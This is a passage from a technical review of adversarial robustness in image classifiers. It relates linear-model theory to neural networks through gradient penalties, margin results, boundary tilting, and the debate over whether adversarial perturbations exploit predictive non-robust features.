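| Transformer, aligned with diffusion gradients | 85.8% | 61.0% | 22.1% |
| Transformer, adversarial, ℓ2 | 72.8% | 43.0% | 8.1% |
| Transformer, adversarial, ℓ∞ | 62.2% | 42.8% | 24.6% |

Alignment training made the ResNet substantially more robust without any adversarial examples, but adversarial training was still better against the attack it used. In the transformer, the diffusion gradients gave the best ℓ2 robustness, while the class mean helped little. Adversarial training was a weak baseline for the transformer because it works poorly on transformers trained from scratch on a data set as small as CIFAR-10.

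Data were even scarcer on STL, which has 5,000 training images. Under ℓ2 attacks with a budget of 0.5, a ResNet-18 was 66.0% accurate with diffusion gradients, 58.9% with the class mean, and 46.0% with ℓ2 adversarial training. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, diffusion gradients and ℓ2 adversarial training gave similar accuracies of 29.3% and 30.5%.

An arbitrary image of the class worked about as well as the class mean on the CIFAR-10 ResNet, so a reference that captures what the class has in common was not necessary for the gain. The linear case suggests another reason why these references help. If each class score had a gradient of exactly r − x, length included, it would equal −½‖x − r‖² plus a constant. The difference between two such scores is

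(r₁ − r₂)·x + a constant

This is a linear classifier whose weight vector points from one representative to the other. If the representatives are the class means, the weight vector points in the mean-difference direction. The extra term may therefore make the network more robust partly by making its score differences closer to linear. But the term controls only the directions of the gradients, so the network need not come close to this limit.

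Ganz and colleagues judged perceptual alignment by looking at images after large targeted changes. When they gave the diffusion gradients more weight in the loss, these images looked more like the target class and the networks became more robust. Adding this loss term to TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, raised accuracy from 43.5% to 45.8% under ℓ∞ attacks and from 57.4% to 62.7% under ℓ2 attacks, which the training had not used.

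Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues had already tested whether aligning input gradients makes networks more robust, by rewarding alignment with the smallest edit that changes the class. This improved robustness on all six of their data sets, but better-aligned networks were not always more robust. On MNIST, alignment was 0.592 with the reward and 0.181 with adversarial training, yet the adversarially trained network was more robust. On a pixel scale from −1 to 1, it misclassified half the test images at an ℓ∞ perturbation of 0.554, compared with 0.325 for the network trained with the reward. An attack that does not use gradients gave the same ranking, with perturbations of 0.489 and 0.308. These results are a reason for caution when using gradient alignment, as *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (2026) proposes, to compare the robustness of networks trained by different methods.

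## Which of the linear results have been proved for neural networks?

A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and computes a linear function on each one, so the formulas for a linear classifier's margin and largest change in score hold exactly within a region. The results about training are harder to extend. A network multiplies the weights of one layer by those of the next, so its loss is not convex, and the size of its parameters no longer determines the size of its input gradient. Most proofs assume very small budgets, networks with one hidden layer or simple data.

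### The penalty on the gradient

An adversary can change a linear classifier's score by at most ε‖w‖∗. A network with one output per class has a matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian J(x), whose rows are the input gradients of the outputs. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, measure the Jacobian by its operator norm:

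N(x) = max over v of size one: the size of J(x)v

The size of v is measured in the adversary's norm, but the change in the outputs can be measured in a different one. If there is only one output, J(x) is a single row and N(x) is the dual norm of the gradient.

Suppose a matrix has rows (3, 4) and (1, −2). An ℓ∞ change of 0.1 in the input can move the first output by up to 0.7 and the second by up to 0.3, so the operator norm is 0.7/0.1 = 7 when inputs and outputs are both measured in ℓ∞. When both are measured in ℓ2, the norm is the largest singular value, about 5.12.

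Roth and colleagues add a multiple of the largest change in the outputs to the standard loss:

loss(f(x), y) + λ · max { size of f(x + δ) − f(x) : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε }

If every allowed change stays within one linear region, f(x + δ) − f(x) equals J(x)δ, and the added term is exactly λεN(x). Their theorem shows that, in the limit of very large steps, the usual iterative attack performs the same calculation as a standard iterative method for finding N(x). Each iteration multiplies the current change by J(x) to get the resulting change in the outputs, then uses that result to find the input change that increases this response most.

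One gradient step finds the worst change for a single linear score, but generally not for several outputs. Roth and colleagues use this to explain why training on single-step attacks protects poorly against iterative ones. For some pairs of norms, such as ℓ∞ for inputs and ℓ2 for outputs, computing N(x) is NP-hard, so the exact worst case can be infeasible to compute even within one region.

The penalty λεN(x) is outside the loss because this adversary maximises the change in the outputs instead of the classification loss. The penalty therefore still applies to examples with large margins, where the term ε‖w‖∗ inside the logistic loss has little effect.

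The equivalence becomes approximate once the attack crosses into another region. In 2019, Roth and colleagues measured how far a seven-layer convolutional network departed from its linear approximation on CIFAR-10. After adversarial training, the approximation was good for perturbations up to the size used in training, whereas the standard network departed from it at much smaller perturbations. The theorem therefore describes networks that are already robust better than it describes networks at the start of training.

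Training with the ℓ2 version of the penalty made networks as robust as adversarial training did, at the same standard accuracy. Penalising the largest singular value of each layer's weight matrix had little effect. The product of these values bounds the Jacobian at every input, but the bound can be very loose near the data.

### Sparse gradients under ℓ∞ attacks

For a linear classifier, adversarial training with ℓ∞ attacks penalises the ℓ1 norm of the weights. In *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) prove a related result for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Their objective is the standard loss plus weight decay of strength λ and the average amount by which an attack can move the score in the harmful direction. When ε is small, that amount is about ε‖∇f(x)‖₁ per example. This objective matches ordinary adversarial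 training only for special losses.

The theorem lets the numbers of examples and hidden units grow while ε and λ shrink to zero at the same rate. For instance, with n examples and n hidden units, both can equal n^(−1/3). A subsequence of the trained networks then approaches a function that has the lowest possible expected loss and, among all such functions, minimises

average of ‖∇f(x)‖₁ + α·C(f)

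Here α is the limit of λ/ε, and C(f) is the smallest amount of weight decay with which an infinitely wide network can represent f. For a linear function, this sum is ‖w‖₁ + α‖w‖₂. Li and colleagues found the same combination of norms for linear classifiers on separable data, where the ℓ2 part came from gradient descent instead of weight decay.

Because ε goes to zero, the theorem describes only a choice between equally accurate functions. With the logistic loss, there is no such choice, because at most one function has the lowest expected loss. This follows from the loss being strictly convex in the score and the theorem's assumption that the data density is positive throughout the domain. The choice can matter for other losses, such as absolute error, if the two classes are equally likely in some region. In the linear theory, by contrast, soft-thresholding removes features weaker than a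 fixed ε and stops removing them as ε shrinks.

The experiments used larger networks and budgets that did not shrink to zero. In ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, higher ℓ∞ budgets lowered the average ℓ1 norm of the gradients and left more entries below fixed thresholds. Shrinking a gradient has both effects even if its direction stays the same. Hoyer sparsity is better evidence of sparsity because it compares the ℓ1 norm with the ℓ2 norm and does not depend on the gradient's length. As the linear theory would suggest, it also rose with the ℓ∞ budget, but neither ℓ2 adversarial training nor weight decay increased it.

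### Margins in parameter space

Stacked linear layers still compute a linear function, whose weight vector is the product of the layers' matrices. Ji and Telgarsky (2018) proved that standard training with the logistic loss on separable data turns this product towards the ℓ2 maximum-margin direction, as it does for a single layer. Lyu and Zhu (2022), in *Implicit bias of adversarial training for deep neural networks*, proved that adversarial training of deep linear networks also approaches the maximum-margin direction of the original data. This agrees with the single-layer theorem for ℓ2 attacks, in which the adversary does not affect the limiting direction.

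Results for nonlinear networks usually assume homogeneity, which means that multiplying all the parameters by a positive number c multiplies the score f(x) by a fixed power of c. For a ReLU network with L layers and no biases, that power is L. The network's margin in parameter space is the smallest y·f(x) on the training set divided by ‖θ‖ᴸ, where θ is the vector of all the parameters.

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, studied standard training. They proved that once the loss is low enough, a smoothed version of this margin keeps growing. The direction of θ approaches a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for

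minimise ‖θ‖₂ subject to y·f(x) ≥ 1 for every training example

For a linear classifier, θ is w and this is the ordinary maximum-margin problem. For a network, a point that satisfies the conditions may not be the minimum. Lyu and Zhu extended the result to adversarial training by using attacked examples in the constraint.

A 2022 survey, *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, listed non-homogeneous networks, such as ResNets, as an important open problem. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2025) extended Lyu and Li's theorem to nearly homogeneous networks, if training reaches a small enough loss.

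Other work studies different optimisers under standard training. *Flavors of Margin* (2024) covers steepest descent in any norm. The result for Adam depends on a small constant that the algorithm adds for numerical stability. A 2021 analysis found that Adam with this constant is biased towards large ℓ2 margins in parameter space, but *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) notes the objection that the constant is usually negligible in practice. For linear models, an analysis of Adam without the constant found a bias towards large ℓ1 margins, as with sign gradient descent.

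### Why a large parameter margin can leave a network fragile

Lyu and Li suggested that training for longer might improve robustness because it increases the margin. In a linear classifier, the ℓ2 margin in parameter space is the distance from the nearest training input to the decision boundary, but the two can differ greatly in a network.

Take 100 inputs, each with the value 10 in a different coordinate and zeros elsewhere. Half of them belong to each class. Among two-layer ReLU networks without biases, one with only two hidden units has the smallest parameters that give every example a score of at least 1 in the correct direction:

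f(x) = [max(0, S₊) − max(0, S₋)] / 10

S₊ is the sum of the 50 coordinates used by class +1, and S₋ is the sum of the 50 used by class −1. An adversary can bring an input of class +1 to the boundary by lowering each coordinate in S₊ by 0.1 and raising each one in S₋ by 0.1. Both sums are then 5 and the score is zero. This change has an ℓ2 norm of only 1, although inputs of different classes are 14.1 apart.

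A network with a threshold in each hidden unit is much more robust:

f(x) = [sum over class +1 coordinates of max(0, xᵢ − 5) − the same sum over class −1 coordinates] / 5

Any change with an ℓ2 size below 5 leaves the large coordinate above 5 and the others below 5, so the prediction stays correct. Small changes spread over many coordinates no longer add up to a large effect. The thresholds are essential, because with one hidden unit per input and no thresholds, a change of size 1.4 is enough to reach the boundary.

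Minimising the length of θ rules out the robust network. For a hidden unit with input weights u and output weight a, rescaling u and a in opposite directions leaves the function unchanged and can reduce the unit's contribution to half the squared length of θ to |a|·‖u‖, but no further. These minimum contributions total 1.41 for the two-unit network and at least 20 for the network with thresholds. The two-unit network's margin of 1 is also the largest that a linear classifier can achieve on these inputs. A network can achieve a larger margin, but standard training doesn't reward this.

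According to *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2024), Frei and colleagues (2023) proved that training leads to this kind of fragility on clustered data. If the clusters are only weakly correlated, a two-layer ReLU network trained by gradient descent with very small steps classifies new inputs well but fails under small attacks. One can explicitly construct a two-layer network that is much more robust. Under other assumptions on the data, every two-layer network that satisfies the first-order conditions is fragile, even if it is not at the exact minimum.

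The two-unit network is fragile because each unit sums 50 separate features. Under attacks with an ℓ2 budget between 1 and 5, it misclassifies every training input, while the network with thresholds classifies them all correctly. The adversarial loss can therefore be lower for a network that keeps the features separate, but the loss is not convex, so gradient descent may not find that network.

*MMA Training* (2018) shows that adversarial training maximises either a lower or an upper bound on margins in input space. Only raising the lower bound guarantees a larger margin, and the paper proposes a method that instead adapts the perturbation budget to each example. For classes separated by a margin, theorists have proved stronger guarantees for two-layer networks with leaky ReLU units, which shrink negative inputs instead of setting them to zero.

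### Gradients perpendicular to the data

If the training inputs lie in a linear subspace, a linear classifier whose weights start at zero has no input gradient perpendicular to that subspace, because each step of standard training only adds multiples of the training inputs to the weight vector w.

A ReLU network cannot start at zero, because all its hidden units would output zero and no parameter would receive a training gradient. Its initial weights are usually random. In a two-layer network without biases,

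f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ·max(0, uⱼ·x)

each training step changes the vector uⱼ by a combination of the training inputs. The part of uⱼ perpendicular to the data subspace therefore keeps its random initial value, however long training lasts. At an input x, the perpendicular part of the network's gradient is the sum of aⱼ times these random parts over the active hidden units.

Suppose inputs have 1,000 entries but lie in a 10-dimensional subspace. Let the initial entries of each uⱼ have variance 1/1000, and let the m output weights be fixed at ±1/√m. About half the units are active at any input, so the part of the gradient perpendicular to the subspace has length about √(½ · 990/1000) ≈ 0.70 for any large m. A perpendicular change of size 1.4 is therefore roughly enough to cancel a score of 1. By comparison, x has length about 32 if its entries have a typical size of 1.

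Smaller initial weights reduce this vulnerability, and weight decay gradually removes it by shrinking every part of uⱼ at each step. ℓ2 adversarial training also acts on the perpendicular part, because the attacked inputs lie outside the subspace. In each active unit, a training step changes the perpendicular part of uⱼ by a negative multiple of aⱼ times the gradient's perpendicular part. Together, these changes shorten the gradient's perpendicular part. This calculation assumes that the attack switches no units on or off, but it gives a mechanism for the loss of off-manifold sensitivity that Srinivas and colleagues measured in deep networks.

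Walker and colleagues apply a similar argument to individual inputs. In a piecewise linear network without biases, the outputs at x are J(x)x, where J(x) is the Jacobian of the outputs with respect to the input. Adding a vector perpendicular to x to any row of J(x) leaves these outputs unchanged, so the gradient of the loss at x does not remove the added vector. When random noise is added to x, however, that vector does affect the outputs. Their method penalises the average squared change in the outputs caused by such noise, which for small noise is proportional to the sum of the squared entries of J(x).

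They consider networks with a limit on the size of the Jacobian J(x) and offset at each training example x. They prove that if the loss on each example can change independently of the others, the best such network has rows of J(x) parallel to x. The linear distance formula shows why this could help robustness. The distance is (w·x + b)/‖w‖, where w is the difference between the rows for two classes and b is the corresponding offset.

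The first part, w·x/‖w‖, reaches its maximum of ‖x‖ when w points along x. This direction therefore gives the largest distance among local linear functions with a limit on |b|/‖w‖. A linear classifier has only one w and usually cannot align it with every input, while a network's gradient can vary from input to input.

This distance is measured to the decision boundary of the local linear function, so it can exceed the network's true margin. In the example with 100 inputs, a gradient parallel to the input and an offset of zero would give a distance of 10. But inputs of opposite classes are 14.1 apart, so no classifier can have a margin above 7.1 at both of them.

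Alignment also depends on the amount of training data. It fell on a subset of MNIST as Walker and colleagues increased data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images. They also tested the idea on tabular data by changing the starting point of recursive feature machines, kernel models that learn which input directions matter. Average alignment rose from 0.31 to 0.38 and the attack success rate fell from 71.6% to 68.3%, but standard accuracy also fell, from 84.9% to 83.2%.

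### How far the best boundary moves

Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, remove the restriction to any type of model. They compare the classifier with the highest possible robust accuracy against the Bayes classifier, which has the highest possible standard accuracy. Within any bounded part of the input space, they prove that the distance between the two decision regions is at most

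- Cε if the Bayes boundary is smooth, in a sense suited to the adversary's norm
- C√ε if it may have corners

The constant C depends on the data distribution and the norm but not on ε. The class densities must be continuous, and the difference between them must grow at least in proportion to the distance from the Bayes boundary. An earlier bound had the form ε^(1/(d+2)), which is weak when the number of input entries d is large.

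In one dimension, the reason for the ε rate is simple. Suppose class +1 lies to the right of a threshold t, and let ρ₊ and ρ₋ be the densities of the two classes multiplied by their frequencies. The adversary causes errors on inputs of class +1 below t + ε and inputs of class −1 above t − ε. The best threshold therefore satisfies

ρ₊(t + ε) = ρ₋(t − ε)

The Bayes threshold is where ρ₊ = ρ₋. For small ε, the two thresholds differ by an amount proportional to ε, or by less if the densities have equal and opposite slopes there.

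In higher dimensions, the proof considers a point that the robust classifier puts in the wrong class, at distance D from the Bayes boundary. It changes the classification of a ball of radius r near this point and compares the benefit with the cost:

1. The benefit per unit of volume is at least proportional to D, because the correct class becomes more dominant away from the boundary.
2. The cost is about ε/r per unit of volume, because the ball creates a new boundary for the adversary to exploit.
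3. Near a corner, r may have to be proportional to D for the ball to stay on one side of the Bayes boundary. The benefit then exceeds the cost once D is larger than a multiple of √ε.
4. Near a smooth boundary, a ball of fixed radius fits, so the benefit exceeds the cost once D is larger than a multiple of ε.

The robust classifier is already optimal, so no such improvement can exist, and D must stay below these limits.

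The earlier Gaussian example, with μ = (1, 0.1), variances of 1 and 0.01 and an ℓ2 adversary, shows how large the constant can be. At a distance of 1 from the origin, the best robust boundary is 0.011 from the Bayes boundary for ε = 0.01, 0.092 for ε = 0.05 and 0.44 for ε = 0.1. This shift occurs even when any type of classifier is allowed.

Morris and colleagues contrast their result with the accuracy limit of Tsipras and colleagues, which they describe as a result about linear classifiers, but that limit covers every classifier. The two results are still compatible, because the strong feature in Tsipras and colleagues' example takes only two values and so has no continuous density. Morris and colleagues' theorem also allows a large displacement at any particular budget if C is large.

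The theorem for finite data requires at least roughly (1/ε)^(1.5d) examples, which is 10¹⁵ when d = 10 and ε = 0.1. It also bounds only the position of the boundary. A boundary with small ripples can stay close to the Bayes boundary while its perpendicular direction, and hence the input gradient, varies widely.

The table sets the linear results beside their closest counterparts for networks and unrestricted classifiers.

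| Linear result | Counterpart | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| An attack changes the score by at most ε‖w‖∗ | An attack changes the outputs by at most ε times the Jacobian's operator norm (Roth and colleagues) | All allowed changes stay in one linear region |
| ℓ∞ training penalises ‖w‖₁ | Training favours a small average ℓ1 norm of the gradient among equally accurate functions (Lunk and colleagues) | One hidden layer, a variant of adversarial training, growing data and width, vanishing budget and weight decay |
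| Training approaches a maximum-margin direction | Deep linear networks approach the same direction (Ji and Telgarsky; Lyu and Zhu) | Linearly separable data |
| The limit solves a margin problem | Parameters approach a first-order point of a margin problem in parameter space (Lyu and Li; Lyu and Zhu for attacked examples) | Homogeneous network, sufficiently low training loss |
| Standard training maximises the ℓ2 distance to the nearest training input | This can fail, even when a robust network exists (Frei and colleagues) | Two-layer ReLU network, weakly correlated clusters |
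| Starting from zero, w has no part perpendicular to the data | Random initial weights leave such a part in the gradient | Two-layer ReLU network without biases, data in a subspace, no weight decay |
| The ℓ2 distance from x is largest when w points along x, for a given limit on the offset | The same holds for the network's local linear function (Walker and colleagues) | Limited Jacobian and offset, independently adjustable losses |
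| For two Gaussian classes, the robust boundary approaches the Fisher boundary as ε shrinks | The robust boundary stays within Cε or C√ε of the Bayes boundary (Morris and colleagues) | Unrestricted classifier, continuous densities that separate steadily away from the boundary |

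## Do deep networks fail for the reason that linear models do?

Theorems about simplified networks don't establish why a standard image classifier fails under tiny changes to its input. Researchers have attributed the failure to the network's nearly linear response to its input, a decision boundary tilted by overfitting, weak patterns that do predict the label, and features that share directions inside the network. Each proposed cause has a counterpart in a linear model, which helps identify experiments that can distinguish between them.

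### Too linear or too steep?

Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014 that networks are fragile because they behave almost linearly. Designers favour units such as ReLU partly because nearly linear functions are easy to optimise. If a network is nearly linear, an attack that is exact for a linear classifier should also work on it. Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method is such an attack. It adds ε·sign(∇loss) to the input in a single step, where ∇loss is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input.

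This step made a maxout network misclassify 89.4% of handwritten digits at ε = 0.25 and a convolutional network misclassify 87.2% of CIFAR-10 images at ε = 0.1. When Goodfellow and colleagues varied the step size for one digit, the class scores changed piecewise linearly and the predictions stayed wrong over a wide range of step sizes. This is evidence against an older idea that adversarial examples lie in rare, isolated pockets of the input space.

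Goodfellow and colleagues also tried to explain transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one network to fool others. They suggested that all networks resemble the linear classifier trained on the same data. To test this, they made adversarial examples for a maxout network and gave them to a linear classifier. On the digits that both models got wrong, the two models chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. When they compared the maxout network with a radial basis function network, which responds only to inputs near a stored point, the agreement was 54.3%. The difference fits the hypothesis, but some agreement would arise anyway because certain digits look alike.

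*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested a strict version of the hypothesis by checking whether an image and its adversarial version lie in the same linear region of the network. They did not, and the path between them crossed more region boundaries than a path in a random direction. The paper concludes that the linear explanation is false. The result does rule out a single linear region, but counting regions doesn't measure how far the network departs from a linear function, because a path can cross many boundaries while the network's slope hardly changes.

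A more serious problem is that robust networks can be more linear than fragile ones. Roth and colleagues found that the linear approximation held over larger distances after adversarial training. Ilyas and colleagues add that some adversarial examples violate local linearity and that less linear classifiers are not more robust. These findings suggest that vulnerability depends on how steeply the scores change rather than how linear they are.

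### Penalising the gradient on unperturbed images

If the loss is nearly linear within an ℓ∞ budget, its worst value is approximately

loss + ε‖∇loss‖₁

Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, trained networks to minimise this sum with its two terms weighted by 0.8 and 1.2. Training used no attacked images. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet for a Swin transformer, a type of vision transformer. AutoAttack generated the attacks under ℓ∞ budgets.

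| Training | No attack | ε = 1/255 | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.8% | 72.0% | 66.2% | 51.6% |
| Adversarial | 77.2% | 72.5% | 67.4% | 56.1% |

At the largest attack budget, the gradient penalty reached 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training with about 60% of the computation. The gap in accuracy is smaller at smaller budgets, as expected if it comes from curvature that a first-order approximation leaves out. However, adversarial training was run only at ε = 4/255, and training with a smaller budget might have done better against the weaker attacks.

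Earlier work had found gradient penalties much less effective. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues traced the difference to the activation function. They trained versions of a ResNet-50 that differed only in whether they used ReLU or a smooth alternative, GeLU or SiLU. The attacks had a budget of 4/255.

| Activation | Gradient penalty, no attack | Gradient penalty, attacked | Adversarial training, no attack | Adversarial training, attacked |
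|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.9% | 6.8% | 59.5% | 31.6% |
| GeLU | 60.3% | 30.0% | 59.3% | 32.6% |
| SiLU | 61.8% | 30.6% | 60.6% | 33.4% |

The gradient of a ReLU network's score jumps at the boundaries between linear regions. To lower the penalty, training must compute how this gradient changes with the parameters, and ordinary differentiation leaves out the jumps. Adversarial training avoids this problem because it evaluates the network at the attacked image, after the attack has crossed any boundaries.

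The ReLU network's accuracy on unperturbed images also collapsed, so its training failed, and the result does not show that a ReLU network with small gradients would be fragile. In the smooth networks, controlling the first-order term at the training images was enough to prevent most of the damage. The experiment does not explain why standard training makes the gradients so large. On ImageNet, the average ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient was 3,892 for a standard Swin transformer and 37 for an adversarially trained one.

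Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also tried to control only the gradient's direction, by rewarding alignment between the gradients of likely classes and a map of the image's edges. With this training, the Swin transformer reached 76.8% accuracy without an attack and 35.0% under attack at ε = 4/255. They conclude that the gradient's resemblance to the image is a cause of robustness.

Another possible explanation is that part of the gain comes from smaller gradients of the differences between class scores, which determine the prediction. The edge map is the same for every class, so the reward pushes the gradients of all likely classes in the same direction. As the gradients of two class scores become more alike, the gradient of their difference can shrink.

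### A boundary tilted towards the data

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, rejected the argument that linear models are fragile because their inputs have many dimensions. An attack's effect on the score grows with the number of pixels, but so does the score itself if the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution. They enlarged images of 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and trained a linear support vector machine on each size. Both had an error of 2.7%, and fooling either one on 99% of the images took a typical change of about 0.16 per pixel.

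This is a valid objection to counting pixels alone. But extra dimensions can also let a classifier succeed with weaker signals, and enlarging an image doesn't test that. Suppose d independent features each have variance 1 and class means of ±η. Weighting them equally gives an accuracy of Φ(η√d), which is 97.7% both for 100 features with η = 0.2 and for 10,000 features with η = 0.02. An ℓ∞ attack of size η reduces either classifier to chance, so the attack on the classifier with 10,000 features can be a tenth as large.

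Tanay and Griffin also built a task in which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples in the usual sense. The left half of every image is random noise, and the right half is black for one class and white for the other. The trained classifier put no weight on the left half and spread its weight evenly over the right. To reach the boundary along the weight vector, an attacker has to turn the right half grey, which makes the image ambiguous to a person too.

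They then replaced 5% of the images with pure noise, so that no classifier could have an error below 2.5%. A support vector machine with a suitable penalty still found nearly the right weights, at an angle of 3° to the mean difference. Without the penalty, it fitted every training image, including the noise. This maximised the smallest margin on the training set but made the average margin very small. The angle rose to 87°, and changes too faint to see could fool the classifier.

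The same happened with real 3s and 7s. As Tanay and Griffin weakened the penalty, the angle rose from 4° to 83°. The weights began to look like noise when the classifier started to overfit, with training error falling and test error rising. The perturbations of deep networks also look like noise, so Tanay and Griffin suggested that a nonlinear form of the same overfitting makes deep networks fragile. They did not test this on a deep network.

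One of their own results shows that a strong tilt can occur without poor accuracy. When they rescaled the images before training so that directions with little variance counted as much as the others, the angle reached 90°, but the test error fell slightly, to 1.5%. The penalty no longer prevented the tilt because it acted on the rescaled features instead of the pixels.

Kim, Seo and Jeon applied the idea to adversarial training in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019). They conjectured that adversarial training removes the tilt along directions of low variance, which would keep the gradient close to the image manifold. This fits their observation that stronger adversarial training moved adversarial examples closer to the manifold, as well as later measurements of off-manifold sensitivity by Srinivas and colleagues. However, both overfitting and a fragile but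 useful signal can tilt a boundary in this way.

### Weak patterns that predict the label

To tell these two causes apart, Ilyas and colleagues asked whether a new network could learn anything useful from adversarial perturbations. For each training image, they chose a target class and changed the image slightly until a standard network assigned it to that class. They then gave the image the target label, so the resulting data set looks mislabelled to a person. For example, a dog that the network mistook for a cat was labelled "cat".

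They trained new networks on these images in the standard way and tested them on normal images with correct labels. The version of ImageNet they used has nine broad classes.

| Training data | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, target fixed by the original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

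The fixed relabelling is the stricter test. If every dog image is labelled "cat", a network that learns from the visible dog will classify normal dogs as cats. To classify them correctly, it must learn from the perturbations in images of other classes that were relabelled "dog".

Two of the earlier Gaussian examples show what this experiment can detect. In each, we shift every input by 0.3 towards the other class, along the classifier's weight vector, which flips most of the classifier's predictions. We give each shifted input the other class's label, fit the most accurate linear classifier to the relabelled inputs, and test it on unmodified inputs.

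- **A useful fragile coordinate.** With μ = (1, 0.1) and variances of 1 and 0.01, the original weights are (1, 10). The new weights point along (−1, 20.5) and have an accuracy of 67.7% on normal inputs. The new classifier has the wrong sign for the robust coordinate but the right sign for the fragile one.
- **A useless tilt.** With μ = (1, 0) and variances of 1 and 0.0001, suppose the original weights are (1, 5). The new classifier has an accuracy of 48.7%, which is close to chance, because its largest weight is on a coordinate that says nothing about the class of a normal input.

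The results on images resemble the example with the useful coordinate. Ilyas and colleagues therefore argue that standard attacks exploit patterns that also predict the labels of new images, and that overfitting to a finite sample can't be the whole explanation. This is consistent with the linear account, because standard training in their Gaussian theorems also relies on useful directions along which a small perturbation can change the prediction.

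They also ran the reverse experiment, trying to remove the fragile patterns from the training data. For each CIFAR-10 image, they started from a different, randomly chosen image and changed it until an adversarially trained network had nearly the same activations in its last hidden layer for both images. They then gave the changed image the first image's label. In the resulting "robustified" data set, the patterns that the robust network uses should still predict the label, and the rest should be unrelated to it. As a control, they built a second data set the same way, using a standard network.

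| Training | No attack | ℓ2, ε = 0.25 | ℓ2, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0% |
| Standard, images built from a standard network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0% |
| Standard, "robustified" images | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |

Changing only the data thus made networks from standard training much more robust, though still far less robust than adversarially trained ones. The data set also depends on adversarial training, because a robust network determined which patterns the data kept.

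### How much do the perturbations teach?

Some of the accuracy after random relabelling comes from robust features. The random target has no link to the original image, so even a tiny push of a robust feature towards the target creates a weak correlation that a new network can learn. To measure this, Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, trained a linear model on only ten features from a robust linear classifier. It reached 23.5% on the normal CIFAR-10 test set, where guessing gives 10%. The total for CIFAR-10 is 63.3%, not the 88% that Goh uses for comparison, which is the ImageNet result.

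With the fixed relabelling, the same method gave 6.8%, which is below chance. The robust features still indicated the original class, so using them led the model to the wrong label. Goh concluded that fragile patterns plausibly account for most of the 43.7%. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had designed the fixed relabelling to rule out such leakage.

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, treated the experiment as a special case of learning from another model's errors. Wallace trained a model on unmodified images with entirely wrong labels, and it still generalised to the normal test set. Good accuracy after training on wrong labels therefore does not by itself show that the information came from a perturbation. Under the fixed relabelling, however, the labels depend only on the original class, so without the perturbations the network would learn to be consistently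 wrong.

A new network learns almost nothing from some other adversarial examples. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, searched for changes to images that fool one ResNet-18 while ten others, trained from different starting weights, still recognise the original class. Nakkiran then repeated the fixed relabelling on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 budget of 2.5.

| | Standard attack | Nakkiran's attack |
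|---|---|---|
| Fools the attacked network | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| Fools a newly trained network | 82.5% | 1.7% |
| Accuracy on normal images after training on relabelled ones | 33.2% | 2.8% |
| Agreement with the shifted labels after this training | 27.3% | 70.8% |

The new network trained on Nakkiran's examples mostly learned to associate the visible content with the wrong labels. Networks therefore have their own weaknesses in addition to those that come from shared patterns in the data.

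Nakkiran also gave an example in which the data contain no fragile signal. Each image is all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. On a pixel scale from −1 to 1, a linear classifier can resist ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.9. A ResNet-18 was robust after one pass through the data, but once it had fitted 99.9% of the training labels, a change of 0.01 could flip almost every test prediction. This resembles Tanay and Griffin's example with corrupted images, but in a deep network.

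Ilyas and colleagues accepted that such examples exist and said they had never claimed useful patterns were the only cause. They argued that Nakkiran's results strengthen the link between useful patterns and transfer, since the examples that taught nothing also failed to transfer. In their own experiment with five network designs, attacks on the original network most often fooled the designs that learned most from the relabelled images.

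In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) questioned whether these patterns are useful for anything except predicting labels. They built robust and non-robust data sets with the activation-matching method, then trained networks on them without labels to recognise altered copies of the same image, fill in missing patches or remove noise. They then used a linear classifier on top of each network to measure how useful its features were.

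For each data set, Li and colleagues divided the resulting accuracy by the accuracy obtained from normal images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across these methods and ordinary supervised training was 0.79 for the robust images and 0.31 for the non-robust ones. Adversarial examples also transferred poorly between networks trained in different ways. Li and colleagues therefore describe non-robust features as shortcuts specific to one way of learning.

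The linear account offers a partial explanation. In the example with μ = (1, 0.1), both coordinates are equally useful for separating the classes, but the fragile one accounts for only 1% of the total variance of the inputs, so a method that learns by reconstructing its inputs gains almost nothing from reconstructing that coordinate accurately. Because a pattern can predict labels well and still be nearly useless for reconstruction, the results of Li and colleagues limit what "useful" means but do not refute the relabelling experiment.

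They also found that training on the robustified images, with or without labels, gave little robustness against AutoAttack with ℓ∞ changes. Ilyas and colleagues had built and tested their robustified images with ℓ2 changes. Robustness in one norm need not carry over to another, so both results can be correct, but the benefit of filtering the data looks narrower than it did in 2019.

### Features that share directions

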